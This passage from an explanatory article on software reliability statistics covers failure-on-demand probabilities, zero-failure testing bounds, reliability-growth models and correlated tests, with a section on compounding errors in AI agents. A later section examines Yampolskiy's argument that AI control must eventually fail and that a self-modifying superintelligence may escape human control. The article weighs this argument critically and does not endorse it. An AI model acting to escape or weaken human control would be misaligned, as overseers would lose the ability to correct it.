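The last condition is the hardest to check. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

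They insist that the two input distributions must be identical, "not merely similar". Some software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it does not do its normal job. If this combination never occurs in the old records but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the profiles otherwise match. The example is sound, but the distributions don't have to be identical for every claim. If a program resets after every demand, replacing one demand in a thousand with a different one can raise its pfd by at most 0.001. An increase of that size would invalidate a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴ but hardly affect a claimed pfd of 0.1.

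Daniels and Tudor dispute the model itself with two examples. A program with a 16-bit counter works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero, much as the Therac-25's one-byte counter did. A program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin replies that neither example follows the rules of the model. The counter carries information from one run to the next, so the runs are not independent. Engineers who want independent runs reset the memory first. In the leap-year case, the date is one of the inputs, and the record contains no 29 February. Littlewood and Strigini call this "a textbook mistake" in sampling.

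These replies are mathematically right, but they don't fully answer the practical worry, because a tester can sample the dates properly only if she realizes that the date matters. The developer in the GPS story was just as sure about satellite signals. Littlewood and Strigini complain that Daniels and Tudor cite no real instances of such misuse, but Ladkin himself says there are many anecdotes of clients wanting to take their figures straight from the table, and he agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should do so.

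### Is the number worth having?

Another objection is that the number measures the wrong thing. Daniels and Tudor quote Leveson's remark that "software-related accidents are usually caused by flawed requirements". They mention an A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 after its software, as specified, delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until there was weight on both main landing gears. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software also followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Testing either program against its requirements would have counted no failure. This fits Leveson's wider complaint that probabilistic assessments reassure people while leaving out the causes of accidents.

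This objection is strong against figures from testing a program against its specification, but weaker against figures from service, because an overrun counts as a failure in the accident record whether the fault was in the code or in the requirements.

Daniels and Tudor themselves rely on the service record. They write that in nearly thirty years no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. They conclude that the standard's methods have been sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, "stated in a rather hand-waving manner". A proper version would have to show that most of these systems achieved the required 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason. In the 2015 thread, Littlewood had inferred from Boeing's accident statistics that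 critical computer systems such as the A320's had demonstrated about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. That record is impressive, but it could only be gathered after the aircraft entered service.

Testing can show that a program meets a more modest target. Sizewell B's software protection system needed a probability of failure on demand of only 10⁻³ because the station also had a hard-wired backup, and Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. They fear that rejecting such methods outright will encourage builders to ask for trust on the grounds that they followed good practice.

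*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how engineers can spend money on the wrong part of a system when they have no estimate of a program's failure probability. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure probability of 10⁻² and C of 10⁻⁵. Without an estimate for A, the engineers may assume an absurdly small figure, such as 10⁻³¹. C then appears to account for nearly all the risk, so they will spend their money on improving it. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for A, and A and B fail independently, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁴. That is ten times the risk from C, so the money should go to A or B.

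An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to get this decision right, and it may take little work to obtain. If only a few million inputs should make a monitoring program shut down a machine, engineers can test them all, although they must still consider unwanted shutdowns. Ashmore concedes that the same approach might take millions of hours of testing for software that runs continuously. Ashmore therefore doubts that standards will ever require such estimates, and warns that engineers who could obtain them but only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

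## Does repetition make a rare failure certain?

Suppose a system has a pfd of p, and each demand is independent of the others. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p and through n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If demands are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n demands is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which grows with every demand if p is above zero. A one-in-a-thousand failure has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a thousand demands, though people often guess that it is bound to happen. The chance is about the same whenever n = 1/p and p is small, because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows. Even with a die, the chance of at least one six in six rolls is close to this, at 67 per cent. With 3/p demands the chance of a failure is about 95 per cent, and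 it never quite reaches 100.

When np is small, it closely approximates the exact answer. For a pfd of 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 demands, np is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.00995. The approximation never understates the risk. *Probability of failure high*, a 2015 blog post, explains why while correcting a podcaster who thought that the probabilities of separate bugs multiply, making the risk grow faster than the number of bugs. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. If three independent bugs each cause a failure 1 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297, slightly less than 3 per cent.

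The chance of any failure in the system's lifetime is at most np, even if the demands are not independent. It falls to p if all the demands succeed or fail together, so for a given pfd, the lifetime risk can lie anywhere between p and np.

### Reactors, airliners and cars

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, applied the formula to three hypothetical cases. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years has to handle 60. A fleet of 400 airliners, each flying 300 times a year for 30 years, makes 3.6 million flights. A million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, make 3 billion trips. Their table gives the probability of getting through all of this without a single failure:

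| Probability of failure per demand, flight or trip | Reactor, 60 demands | Airliners, 3.6 million flights | Cars, 3 billion trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.94 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99994 | 0.027 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.999994 | 0.698 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.9999994 | 0.965 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.99999994 | 0.9964 | 0.05 |

A pfd of 10⁻³ is respectable for the reactor, but in the cars it would mean about three million failures. To have a 90 per cent chance of no failures, the reactor system needs a pfd of about 1.8 × 10⁻³, the airliners 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ and the cars 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

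American aviation guidance from 1985 required catastrophic equipment failures to be "not anticipated to occur" during the service life of an aircraft type. Bertolino and Strigini suggest reading this as a probability below 10 per cent. By that standard, proving that the failure probability was no higher than 10⁻⁷ per flight would not be enough, because it would still allow a 30 per cent chance of a failure somewhere in the fleet.

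### When failure has to come

Under the right conditions, it can be proved that anything repeated often enough will fail. A system's *hazard* is its chance of failing on the next demand, given that it has survived so far. If the hazard never drops below some fixed number h above zero, the chance of surviving n demands is at most (1 − h)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. A system that faces endless demands will therefore eventually fail with probability 1.

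The demands don't have to be independent, but this argument requires that they go on forever and that the probability of failure on each one stay above some fixed positive number, even after a long record of success. People who call failure inevitable rarely check these conditions, and software can violate all of them.

### The program may be perfect

A long record of success may be a sign that the program has no fault. The engineer in the earlier example is 90 per cent sure that a program's pfd is zero and otherwise puts it at 10⁻⁴, so her credence in a failure on the next demand is 10⁻⁵. If she used that credence in the repetition formula as if it were the pfd, she would get a 37 per cent chance of the program surviving 100,000 demands and almost no chance of it surviving a million.

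Both answers are wrong because every demand runs on the same program, which either has the fault or doesn't, and each success is some evidence that it doesn't. After 10,000 successes, her credence that the program is perfect rises from 0.9 to 0.96 by Bayes' theorem.

Bertolino and Strigini get the right answer by splitting survival into two cases. The program is perfect with probability q, the probability of perfection, and then it survives any number of demands. Otherwise it is faulty, with probability 1 − q, and survives n demands with some probability S(n). Therefore

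P(no failure in n demands) = q + (1 − q) · S(n).

Since S(n) cannot be negative, the chance of survival is at least q, however large n is. The engineer's figures give

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ,

which is 0.937 for 10,000 demands and 0.90 for 100,000, a million or a billion.

If the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per trip, which would be extraordinarily hard to demonstrate, the fleet of cars has a 5 per cent chance of operating without a failure. With a justified credence of 0.9 that the software is perfect, the chance is at least 90 per cent. Bertolino and Strigini say that the people they have met who build or approve life-critical software already think this way. These people see an extra round of checking as a way to make it more likely that the program contains no dangerous defect, rather than as a way to lower its failure rate.

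However, a high probability of perfection does not change the *expected number* of failures, which is np whether or not the demands are independent. If the cars ran the engineer's program and nobody recalled them, the expected number over 3 billion trips would be 30,000. She should believe that there will probably be no failures, but that there is a one-in-ten chance of about 300,000. This helps a manufacturer that hopes never to see an accident, but not an insurer that has to cover the average loss.

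The figure of 0.9 also doesn't measure how likely the program is to fail if it does have a fault. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Space Shuttle's software, which was first delivered with a bug that put its computers out of sync in more than one start-up in a hundred. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission and that a single realistic test would have exposed. They therefore want statistical testing even where the case for the program rests mainly on its being free of faults.

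They also warn that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to justify. Such trust is plausible for a very simple program, such as the temperature comparator, or when a proof rules out one narrow kind of failure. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to test the theory that confidence in a program's freedom from faults supports cautious predictions of failure-free operation. How an assessor could put a number on this confidence is a separate problem.

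### The chance may shrink

A system can also survive forever if its hazard is always above zero but falls fast enough. Suppose that its chance of failing on demand number k is 1/k², starting from k = 2, and that the demands are independent. The chance of surviving up to demand n is the product

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/n²).

Each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². In their product, almost everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(2n). This is 0.55 for n = 10 and 0.505 for n = 100, and it tends to ½ as n grows, so the system has an even chance of never failing even though every demand carries some risk.

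If the hazard shrinks to zero more slowly, eventual failure may still be certain. Suppose the first demand always succeeds and the chance of failure on each later demand k is 1/k. The chance of surviving n demands is then ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on up to (n − 1)/n, which cancels to 1/n. The system has a 1 per cent chance of surviving a hundred demands and zero chance of surviving forever.

The answer depends on the sum of the chances of failure on all the demands. The sum of 1/k² from k = 2 onwards is about 0.64, while the sum of 1/k grows without limit. The *Borel–Cantelli lemmas*, two standard theorems of probability, give the general rule. If the sum is finite, then with probability 1 the system fails only finitely many times. If the sum is infinite and the demands are independent, then with probability 1 it fails infinitely often. Without independence, an infinite sum does not make failure certain.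 The engineer's 10⁻⁵ per demand adds up to infinity over endless demands, yet she is right to give the program a 90 per cent chance of never failing.

The hazard tends to shrink when developers repair software during its use. Bishop and Bloomfield showed, under fairly standard assumptions, that a program that starts with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t) after time t in use, where e is about 2.718. Users soon run into faults that trigger often, and developers remove them, so any fault left after long use must trigger rarely. For ten initial faults, the limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour after 10,000 hours and ten times lower after 100,000.

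This limit falls only as fast as 1/t, so it does not by itself rule out failures continuing forever. But if the developers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, and never add a new one, a program with N faults can fail at most N times. This bound is of little use if a single failure is catastrophic, because the program improves only after someone survives a failure and learns from it.

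### Nothing runs forever

Real systems also operate for a limited time. The reactor protection system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would almost certainly fail if the plant ran for ten thousand years, but it has a 94 per cent chance of never failing over its 30 years. An engineer therefore needs to know how many demands the whole fleet will face. If that number is well below 1/p, failure is unlikely, even though it would be almost certain over an unlimited number of demands.

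### Compounding errors in AI agents

The repetition formula has become a popular argument against large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that each token has some chance r of making a correct answer impossible. If these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 0.001, that is 37 per cent for a thousand tokens and practically zero for ten thousand.

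The usual reply is that a model can notice a mistake and correct it. In LeCun's terms, a mistake that the model can still correct leaves the answer in the correct set, so it doesn't count towards r. Correction therefore makes r smaller without changing the shape of the curve. If a model repaired 99 per cent of the errors that would otherwise be fatal, r would fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, and the chance of success would fall to 37 per cent after 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000. LeCun's conclusion about very long answers would still hold if r stayed constant and the errors stayed independent, though neither assumption is obviously true.

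Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked for the same pattern in data on AI *agents*, models that carry out tasks by taking many actions, such as running code. METR, a research organisation, had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and estimated how long each takes a human. An agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the human working time of tasks on which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Ord found that a constant hazard per minute of human time fitted METR's results about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used.

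Each agent would then have a half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. The 80 per cent horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon would be about a seventieth as long.

METR's figures already fitted a constant hazard imperfectly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues report 80 per cent time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, but under a constant hazard they would be only about three times shorter. They also read failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

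In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which has an extra parameter, the shape, that describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if the shape is 1 and falls if the shape is lower. Every model's shape was below 1, typically around 0.6, and the figure for humans was about 0.37.

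For an agent with a one-hour 50 per cent horizon, a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 raises the chance of completing a four-hour task from 6 per cent to 20. But it cuts the longest task the agent can do with 99 per cent reliability from 52 seconds to about three. That last figure is very uncertain, as Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and makes the 99 per cent horizon twenty times longer. An agent with this kind of falling hazard is still certain to fail eventually on an endless task, because the Weibull survival curve goes to zero.

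It is also unclear whether the hazard within a task falls as an agent works. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half 1 per cent, and that these risks never change. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5 per cent. After an hour, nearly all the runs that have not failed are on the easier tasks, so the average risk is close to 1 per cent, although no single task has become safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, provided the curve slopes gently enough.

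Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of multiplications and additions. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model ran 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The longer lists of numbers in the long version's prompt seem to have been the biggest single reason for the lower score.

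The same thing happened in three further experiments, one with a second model, gpt-oss-20b. These are small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other agents. But the effect is a reason not to predict reliability on a long task by compounding an error rate measured on short ones, because the prediction may be too optimistic.

The hazard also changes from one generation of models to the next. When Ord wrote in 2025, METR's time horizons were doubling every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, puts the growth at about tenfold a year.

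### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reduced the error rate without using a better model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, the leading models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six discs, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

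At an error rate of one in a thousand per move, the chance of making all the moves correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and held a vote. The system kept asking for the same move until one answer was a set number of votes, m, ahead of every other. If r is the error rate and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other, the correct move wins with probability

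1 / (1 + (r / (1 − r))ᵐ).

For r = 0.001, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move. That is not enough, because over a million moves it again gives roughly a 63 per cent chance of failure. A lead of three reduces the rate to one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

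The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at the same error rate, a lead of five would give the same 99.9 per cent for a trillion steps. If the lead kept growing slowly as the task went on, the chance of error on step k could shrink as fast as 1/k², and an endless task would have some chance of never going wrong. LeCun's formula would still describe a single chain of answers, but it would no longer limit what a system built from such answers can do.

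All this depends on the votes being at least roughly independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on some step, voting makes things worse. When an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the correct one then wins only 23 per cent of the time. In the Hanoi run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by throwing away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which tended to occur when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

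The task was also unusually suitable because the prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, each call received the exact position of the discs, and every step had one correct answer, with answers that could be compared exactly. The experiment shows that a model with a fixed error rate need not fail on a million-step task, but it does not show how to divide a messier job, such as running a company, into steps on which a vote would work.

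### Does AI safety have to fail eventually?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has applied the idea of inevitable failure to AI as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which states that every security system will eventually fail: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." The paper supports this with a list of past failures, including picked locks, robbed bank vaults, counterfeit money and escapes from maximum-security prisons, but offers no proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the statement but calls it a "Fundamental Thesis" instead of a theorem.

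The list shows that people have defeated every *kind* of security system, but not that every individual system fails. Many locks are scrapped without anyone having picked them. And no record of success could count against the rule if its defenders can always answer that we need to wait longer.

In *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024), Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says it would mean writing the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

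Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break this argument into its premises. These include the analogy and the claims that AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves, that they will meet malicious people, that formal verification never gives complete certainty, and that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. One premise, which Yampolskiy left unstated, is that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.

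The analogy with perpetual motion is weak. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine, but no law of physics or mathematics sets a minimum yearly risk for every AI system. Safety also doesn't require "zero bugs", as the Therac-20's protective circuits showed.

Self-modification is a better reason to expect failure, because a probability of perfection applies to one version of a program, and every change can add a new fault. If ten successive versions each had an independent 0.9 probability of being perfect, the probability that all ten were perfect would be 0.35, and with endless versions it would fall to zero. But this again assumes that the versions don't get better. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the probability that no version had a fault would be 0.89. Yampolskiy expects the opposite, because attackers need to find only one weakness and because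 the gap between human and machine intelligence will keep growing. In the interview he grants that defenders can keep up "for a while".

Either forecast could be right, but we can't tell which from repetition alone. Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as putting the probability that advanced AI will kill all humans at 99.99 per cent or higher. For repetition to produce that figure within a century, the risk would have to be about 9 per cent every year. A risk of 1 per cent a year gives 63 per cent over the century, and a risk of 0.01 per cent a year gives 1 per cent. The 99.99 per cent figure therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate of the yearly risk, which can't be derived from a general rule that everything eventually fails.

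The premise that there is no second chance is the hardest to answer. Developers usually make software safer by repairing it after failures, and they can't do this if the first failure kills everyone. LeCun, whose argument about tokens also relies on errors adding up, does not accept the premise. In an interview analysed by Koçak and colleagues, he expects people to develop countermeasures to dangerous AI, as they have for earlier technologies, in a long contest between threats and defences. Koçak and colleagues found that he and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. The two men disagree mainly about how fast its capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures.

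Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conclude that the best achievable result is a "probabilistically safe system". An engineer who certifies airliners would say much the same about them. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of Yampolskiy's case, argues that anything less than 100 per cent safety is not enough when the risk is existential. That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and someone could make it about a single use of a system as well as about a million uses.

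## How much failure-free testing does a small failure probability need?

The repetition formula also works in reverse. A clean run of n independent demands has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tester who has seen one can find the value of p at which that chance falls to some small number α, such as 0.05, and reject everything above it. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the exact upper confidence bound for a test with no failures, at a confidence level of 1 − α. At 95 per cent confidence it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it well known among doctors in 1983, in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The rule is accurate even for quite small samples. After 30 trials without a failure it gives 0.1, and the exact bound is 0.095. For 99 per cent confidence,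 the 3 becomes 4.6.

A reactor shutdown system needs to handle about 4,600 demands without a failure to show, at 99 per cent confidence, that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³. If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, the test lasts about a month. An aircraft system needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, even at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,300 hours a year would take about 900 years to accumulate those hours.

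The bound stays above zero however large n is, so random testing without a failure can't show that a pfd is exactly zero, whereas testing all 65,536 inputs could show this for the comparator.

A system that only just meets its target will probably fail the test. With a pfd of exactly 10⁻³, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 demands without failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its pfd would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly thirty times lower than the target. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but they then need about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000 for 95 per cent confidence. If the developers repair the program after a failure, the testers must restart the count because the repaired program is a new one.

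### What the 95 per cent describes

A confidence level limits how often bad programs pass, but not what share of the programs that pass are bad. Suppose a supplier submits 1,000 programs, all with a pfd just above 0.001, and a tester runs each through 3,000 demands. About 50 will get through without a failure. The tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that each of these has a pfd below 0.001, and all 50 claims will be false.

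A careful supplier submits 900 perfect programs and 100 like the careless supplier's. About 905 pass the test, and the same statement is true of 900 of them. The test passes 5 per cent of the bad programs from each supplier, as it should. But a buyer who knows the suppliers should have almost no confidence in the careless supplier's certificates and more than 99 per cent confidence in the careful supplier's.

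Bayes' theorem combines the test with what the buyer knew before it. Littlewood and Strigini preferred this approach in their 1993 paper. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a system's failure rate and treats all values of it as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, this observer's credence that the system will run for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support only an even chance of surviving a thousand more. Likewise, an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A 95 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours requires 19,000 failure-free hours.

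With this prior, the observer also has a credence of 0.95 that the failure rate is below 3/t, the same bound that the rule of three gives. This is consistent with the even chance, because the bound allows rates close to 3/t, and a system with a rate of 3/t would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting another t hours. The bound is therefore reassuring only if the system has to run without failure for a much shorter time than the test lasted.

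Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such a prior was "rather unrealistic". It makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as likely as one between 0 and 1. It also assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. They asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the chance is already 0.458 before the test. The test raises it only to 0.5, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who can defend only a few prior beliefs can use conservative Bayesian inference, which computes the worst conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

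### Waiting for failures, and fixing them

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion from classical statistics. The two NASA engineers first considered *black-box testing*, in which testers feed a program inputs and check its outputs without looking inside. Their example was a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and they can rarely afford more than ten. A single failure would also give only a crude estimate of the rate.

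In practice, developers repair a program each time it fails. A *reliability-growth model* fits a curve to the record of failures and repairs and predicts how reliable the latest version is. If the trend is steep enough, such a model might seem able to replace most of the failure-free testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the probability fell by a factor of about four with each repair. For a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second, the target of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission means a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the curve, developers would reach that after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that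 bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These calculations are generous to the model, because they assume that a trend fitted to six repairs continues for another eleven orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty in test data from a military-style command and control system. A growth model put the mean time to the next failure at 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement in reliability took nearly twelve times as much testing in total.

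Developers first find the faults that cause errors most often, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Growth models also usually assume that repairs work. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse that fault may be than the old one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that this hasn't happened is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The zero-failure bound applies to that testing too.

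Littlewood and Strigini claimed that a builder who achieved 10⁻⁹ would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time. The two papers did not show that ultra-reliable software is impossible to build, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some very reliable products exist, because the records of many copies in use demonstrate it.

### What faster computers changed

Butler and Finelli also worked out when testing faster than real time would help. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is again 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, the average wait for a failure is 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour and 16 days for one that receives one a month. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so they thought faster testing would help little there. They also expected slower systems to do more work on each input, and pointed out that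 checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. If 10,000 simulators each ran a thousand times faster than real time, they would complete three billion hours of simulated operation in less than two weeks.

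But other doubts limit the claim. The *test harness*, the software that generates inputs and runs the tests, may not represent real use accurately. The test oracle may also miss failures. If it misses half of all failures, the real bound is 6/n instead of 3/n. If it misses every failure of some kind, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

Littlewood and Strigini also corrected the common misreading that they had shown nobody can ever demonstrate a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The 1993 paper does mention 10⁻⁴, but as the best figure that British nuclear guidelines let anyone assume for safety-critical software. The pfd that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they want. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that it "would be absurd" to claim the same limit for a nuclear protection system, which may need only a few lines of code and no operating system,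 as for air traffic control, which relies on huge networks of interacting programs.

Littlewood and Strigini also disliked it when people used their argument to say that aviation's software standard was right not to demand a demonstration of 10⁻⁹, since nobody can provide one. They thought regulators and the public should be told if the evidence gives only limited confidence in a flight-control system before it enters service. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times lower than the 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B's protection system as a whole.

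### When the tests are not independent

The formula 3/n relies on realistic inputs, independent trials, an unchanged system and a tester who recognises every failure. Much the same conditions apply to the service records in the dispute over Annex D.

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, includes realistic inputs in its definition of *statistical testing*. When inputs are unrealistic, the error in the bound depends on which ones the test underrepresents. If the demands that cause failures turn up half as often in the test as in use, the true pfd may be twice the bound. The bound does not account for these demands at all if they never turn up in the test.

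Independence fails when failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why they might. A driverless car may meet a sudden change in conditions and make one mistake after another, or a first failure may corrupt a program's memory and cause more. They use a simple model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous demand failed. Write c for the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. With independent demands, c equals p. In general, the chance of n demands without a failure is

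(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − c)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When p is small, this is nearly the same as the chance of a clean run in (1 − c)n independent demands. The 95 per cent bound is therefore roughly

3 / [(1 − c)n].

If c is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. 3,000 failure-free demands then support a bound of only 0.01, and a bound of 0.001 needs 30,000. If c is 1, all the demands succeed or fail together, so the whole test gives no more evidence than a single demand, and the bound is 0.95. Correlation in the other direction, where one failure makes another less likely, hardly matters for rare failures, because c is already close to zero without correlation and can't go below zero.

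Usually nobody knows c, so Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has some doubt about independence. In one example, she starts 75 per cent confident that a system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to be confident that it is below 10⁻⁴. As failure-free tests accumulate, the confidence she can defend rises at first but eventually falls.

This is odd, because every test has passed. But even a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ should fail at least once in several million independent demands. If it never does, she has to take more seriously the possibility that the tests are all easy in the same way, or that the oracle is missing failures. In either case, a much worse system could have produced the same record. A few isolated failures can then support more confidence than none, since they show that the testing can detect failures.

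Her confidence doesn't collapse in this way if she thinks the system may be perfect, because a perfect system would also never fail. But the doubt still limits her confidence. Suppose her probability of perfection is 0.7 and her credence that the tests are positively correlated is 0.1. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, her confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴ approaches 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88 per cent, as failure-free tests accumulate. To raise it further, she would need a different kind of evidence, such as a check of the oracle.

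These are worst cases, so they show how much confidence the assessor can defend to a sceptic, though she may reasonably have more. In practice, some of the testing budget should go to checking whether the tests are independent and the oracle works.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 the research organisation RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes RAND's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer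 had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

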